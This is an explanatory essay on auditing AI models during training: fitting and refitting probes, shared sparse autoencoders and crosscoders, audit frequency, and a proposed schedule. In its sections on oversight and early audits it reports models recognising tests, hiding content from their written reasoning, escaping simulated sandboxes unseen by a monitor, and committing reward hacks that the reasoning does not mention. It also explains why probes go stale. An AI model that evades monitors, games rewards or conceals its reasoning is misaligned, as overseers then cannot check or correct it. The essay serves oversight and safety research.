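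When researchers can vary a goal, a method from September 2026 would make it easier to compare checkpoints. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du and Liu (2026) train one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from the original model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints together. A feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, so researchers don't have to match features between separate autoencoders as Järve and colleagues did. They could then track the goal's representation at each layer while running a devaluation test on the same checkpoints. If later checkpoints still represented an outcome's new value but no longer acted on it, that would be good evidence that a habit had replaced the goal. If the value still guided their choices but became readable at an earlier layer, the goal would have moved without becoming a habit.

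## When in training to audit a model

Researchers can compare a model's goals across checkpoints only if someone has saved the checkpoints and lets them inspect the model's internals. Outside evaluators usually get access to a model shortly before its release. Developers can look much earlier, but the tests they commit to running during training mainly measure the model's capabilities rather than its internal computation.

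### Who examines what

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared the safety policies of three leading developers. The policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment that are meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Such an evaluation can show that a half-trained model can write malicious software, for instance, but it can't show what goals the model has.

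OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. In practice, someone would have to assess an intermediate checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, assigns sandboxes to the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring to the internal-use stage.

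Several developers also read activations, mostly in models that are already in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for internal traffic in which activation probes are the first of several stages. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* compares probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built to catch misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking. Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers, and Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer. In both systems, a probe that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model.

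Anthropic has also audited models for misalignment by examining their internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates activations into text to look for signs that the model recognized a test. These methods found unwritten signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the related activity in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

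Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. It asks for the raw written reasoning, the activations, the ability to fine-tune and steer the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It does not list earlier checkpoints, although it compared checkpoints of o3 in its joint project with OpenAI. Its staff have also proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that a first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. Their post is about whether a developer's monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, but evaluators working inside the company could probably also examine checkpoints more easily.

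### Two British reports on oversight

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, published two reports in 2026 on how effective audits and monitoring are likely to remain. The first, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that oversight currently depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text, and that many of these properties will probably erode. It lists more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, models may learn to recognize tests or store their memories as vectors instead of text.

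Methods that examine a model's internals could make up for some of these losses, but Taylor and colleagues judge that only simple ones, such as linear probes, are ready for some practical uses. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text, and about how much can be learned from tests that tempt a model to misbehave. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track these properties and report any changes in them.

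The institute has since tracked some of them itself. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The accompanying post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), bases this on tests before deployment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

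- Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes of one test.
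- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

UK AISI measured the 45% on a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The figure excludes episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

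These figures compare different models, each tested near its release, so they can't show when in training a property weakened. A developer that found its new model could do 40 minutes of mathematics without written steps would not know whether this ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, unless it had also run the test between those two stages.

### Reasons to audit early

A model's written reasoning may mention things early in training that it omits later. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4%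 by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while vocabulary related to hacking fell by 61%. That vocabulary stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure.

Someone who read only the final model's reasoning would have found fewer references to hacking and might have concluded that the model had improved. The early checkpoint corrects that impression by providing examples of the hacks from when the model still described them, and a baseline against which 36.4% is clearly worse.

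Waiting until release can also be too late to prevent harm. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that a powerful model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, expects a capable misaligned model to do harm as early as training or internal tests. An earlier checkpoint may also be easier to test. Apollo Research attributes the ability to recognize tests to general reasoning skills that develop during training, so a less trained version should be worse at adjusting its behaviour for an evaluator.

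### Reasons to audit late

The main problem with an early audit is that there may be nothing to find yet. For example, in Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3, beliefs about the grader affected promise-breaking much less at the early checkpoint than at the late one. An auditor who saw only the early result might reasonably have treated it as a minor concern.

Later training can also make an audit's findings out of date. For instance, when Ou and colleagues continued training GPT-2 Small on new biographies, its circuit for recalling facts changed substantially. Users get the final weights, so only an audit of those weights is direct evidence about the model they will use. Taylor and colleagues discuss one design in which a system keeps updating its weights between sessions after deployment. Such a system would have no final weights, so audits would have to continue for as long as people used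 it.

Existing evidence suggests that the best time to audit a model depends on what is being audited. Image features moved between layers mostly early in training, so a map of which layer holds which features goes out of date fastest then. Monitorability often improves over the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning before it levels off or declines, so the first checkpoint is not necessarily the most readable. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the middle step of an inference was partly readable early on and then became less so.

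The best time to look for a property is therefore after it has formed and before it becomes hard to read. Nobody knows in advance when that is, and some properties may never be easy to read. "Early" also has to be defined separately for each training stage, because reinforcement learning starts with a model that already has most of its knowledge but may have none of the habits the new rewards will produce.

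### Why a probe goes stale

An auditor who returns to a model after more training will be tempted to reuse the old probes. A linear probe detects a feature by computing

score = w · h + b

where h is the activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers fixed when the researchers fitted the probe. Further training changes how the network produces h, but w stays the same. If the feature adds activity of strength a in a direction at an angle θ to w, and w has length 1, it raises the score by a × cos θ.

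For illustration, suppose a = 1 and the probe raises an alarm when the score increases by at least 0.7. At first the two directions match (θ = 0°), so the score increases by 1. If training then turns the feature's direction by 60°, the score increases by only 0.5 and the probe doesn't raise an alarm, although the feature is as strong as before.

Training can also make an existing probe unreliable by moving the feature to another layer, encoding it in a non-linear form, or breaking a correlation that the probe relied on. For example, a probe for uncertainty might detect long, hesitant reasoning instead, and stop working when a length penalty shortens the text. Moving a feature to another layer is more likely to break a probe that reads a single layer than one that reads every layer.

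The remedy is to run the old probe and also fit new ones at every layer. In the following invented example, the layer where a feature is easiest to read moves from 9 to 6. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, fitted once at the early checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Layer 9, refitted at each checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.74 |
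| Layer 6, refitted at each checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The frozen probe alone would suggest the feature has almost disappeared. The refitted probe at layer 6 shows that the information is still there and is now easier to read at an earlier layer. If the refitted probe at layer 9 had scored 0.95 instead, the feature would have stayed at that layer and changed direction. If refitted probes failed at every layer, the information might be gone, but the auditor should still try a small non-linear probe and other positions in the text before concluding that it is.

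Refitting can also mislead, because the new probe may succeed by learning something else. Kendiukhov describes control tasks as one safeguard. These test whether a probe can learn an unrelated labelling about as well. If it can, its success reflects the probe more than the network. As with any probe, the auditor also needs a causal test, here by editing the activity at layer 6 and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

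### Following features with a shared dictionary

Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. A shared dictionary, meaning one sparse autoencoder for all the checkpoints, doesn't need a list of properties. In the simplest version, like the one Du and Liu trained for each layer, the activations at checkpoint t for an input x are approximately

h_t(x) ≈ z_{t,1}(x) × d₁ + z_{t,2}(x) × d₂ + …

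The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every checkpoint, and only the strengths z change. If entry 57 responds to mentions of a grader, researchers can plot its average strength on a fixed set of prompts. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over training would mean that the network represents graders more strongly in that direction than before. (These numbers are also invented.)

This version handles a change of direction badly. A feature that turns by 90° would appear as two entries, one fading while the other grows, as if one feature had replaced another. A design called a crosscoder gives each entry a shared strength but a separate direction d_{t,j} for each checkpoint:

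h_t(x) ≈ z₁(x) × d_{t,1} + z₂(x) × d_{t,2} + …

The length of an entry's direction at each checkpoint then shows how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature, and the angle between the directions at two checkpoints shows how far the feature has turned. A length that falls to zero indicates that the feature has disappeared. A frozen probe fails when the angle is large but the length is unchanged.

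Neither version solves the problem completely. A dictionary for one layer can't show that a feature has moved to another layer, so researchers still need to compare layers, for example by checking whether two entries respond to the same inputs. Dictionaries also tend to miss rare features. A dictionary trained on the first ten checkpoints has no entry for a feature that forms at the eleventh, so researchers would have to keep retraining it during a live run.

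### How often to look

Suppose a computation is readable for 2,000 training steps and then changes form. If auditors look every 10,000 steps and the readable period begins at a random time, the chance that an audit falls within it is

2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

If each audit would notice the computation only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 16%. Auditors who look every 2,000 steps will always have one audit inside the period, but in a run of 100,000 steps this takes 50 audits instead of 10. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

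Saving a checkpoint takes much less work than examining it, so a developer can save all 50 and examine most of them only if something looks wrong later. If the final model has a suspicious feature that appeared once and then stayed, auditors can find when it appeared by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which takes about six examinations. This doesn't work for a feature that was readable only briefly, because a checkpoint where it can't be read could come from before or after that period.

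Whether to concentrate audits early depends on when the readable periods occur. With 20 audits spread evenly over the 100,000 steps, the chance of catching a 2,000-step period is 40%. If auditors instead put ten in the first 10,000 steps and ten in the rest, they would catch every early period but only about 22% of later ones. This schedule catches more periods overall if more than about 23% of them fall in the first 10,000 steps. That seems likely for the positions of features in image classifiers, but it may well be false for aims that form during reinforcement learning, which is a reason to keep some audits for late in each stage.

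### A schedule

The following plan combines these considerations. The intervals are starting points, since no one has tested which ones work best.

| Point in training | What auditors do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Choose the prompts, properties and behavioural tests, and write down what they expect | Makes results comparable, and makes it harder to explain away surprises |
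| Pretraining | Save checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 steps and so on, and refit probes at every layer | Follows features while they move most |
| End of pretraining | Add causal tests, and tasks that the model must do without written reasoning | Gives a baseline for the later stages |
| First 300 steps of reinforcement learning | Every 50 steps, run old and refitted probes and score monitorability | Catches early changes in the written reasoning |
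| Rest of reinforcement learning | Every few hundred steps, add devaluation tests and repeat the tasks without written reasoning | Looks for aims that form late and for reasoning that has left the text |
| After each further training stage | Repeat the baseline tests | Shows whether the stage changed earlier results |
| Before release | Audit the exact weights that users will get, including with recognition of tests suppressed | Gives direct evidence about the deployed model |

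Repeating the tests after each training stage matters because different stages affect different properties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that testing only at the end would mix up two causes with different remedies.

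The tests can also go out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra had nearly reached the top of the test suite. Tests of written reasoning also need some variety. OpenAI's own tests of Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, included conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitors and conditions that did not.

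Causal tests take most of the compute. One forward pass records the activations at all layers, so probing 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 passes whether the model has 10 layers or 60. A causal test needs another pass for every change, so patching each of 60 layers separately on those prompts takes 60,000 passes for a single property. Auditors can avoid most of these passes by patching only the few layers where a probe's score has changed. Storage is more manageable. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 50 checkpoints take up 100 terabytes. But a thief could steal any saved copy, and METR warns that even storing a powerful model's weights can be an unacceptable risk.

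Frequent audits also tempt developers to train away the problems that turn up. If developers reward a model for passing a probe or writing innocent-looking reasoning, the model may learn only to pass the test, much as silent hacking increased in Google's small run. Auditors should therefore keep some of their prompts and probes out of training.

### Whether early findings predict the final model

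Some early measurements seem to predict later behaviour. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more it can do without written reasoning once fine-tuned. A developer could therefore get a warning before reinforcement learning starts. However, the evidence is a correlation across models and concerns a general ability, so it gives no reason to think that a model's eventual aims can be predicted at the same point.

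Bad results may not last either. Anwar and colleagues used training to partly restore monitorability in models that had lost it. The same training also helped monitors and probes better predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. A late training stage can therefore make a model easier to inspect than it was at earlier checkpoints.

Auditors could measure how well early findings predict later ones by writing down, at each checkpoint, what they expect to find at the next. If their forecasts are no better than assuming that nothing will change, early audits would still be useful as baselines and for catching harm during training, but auditors could learn little from them about the model the developer releases.
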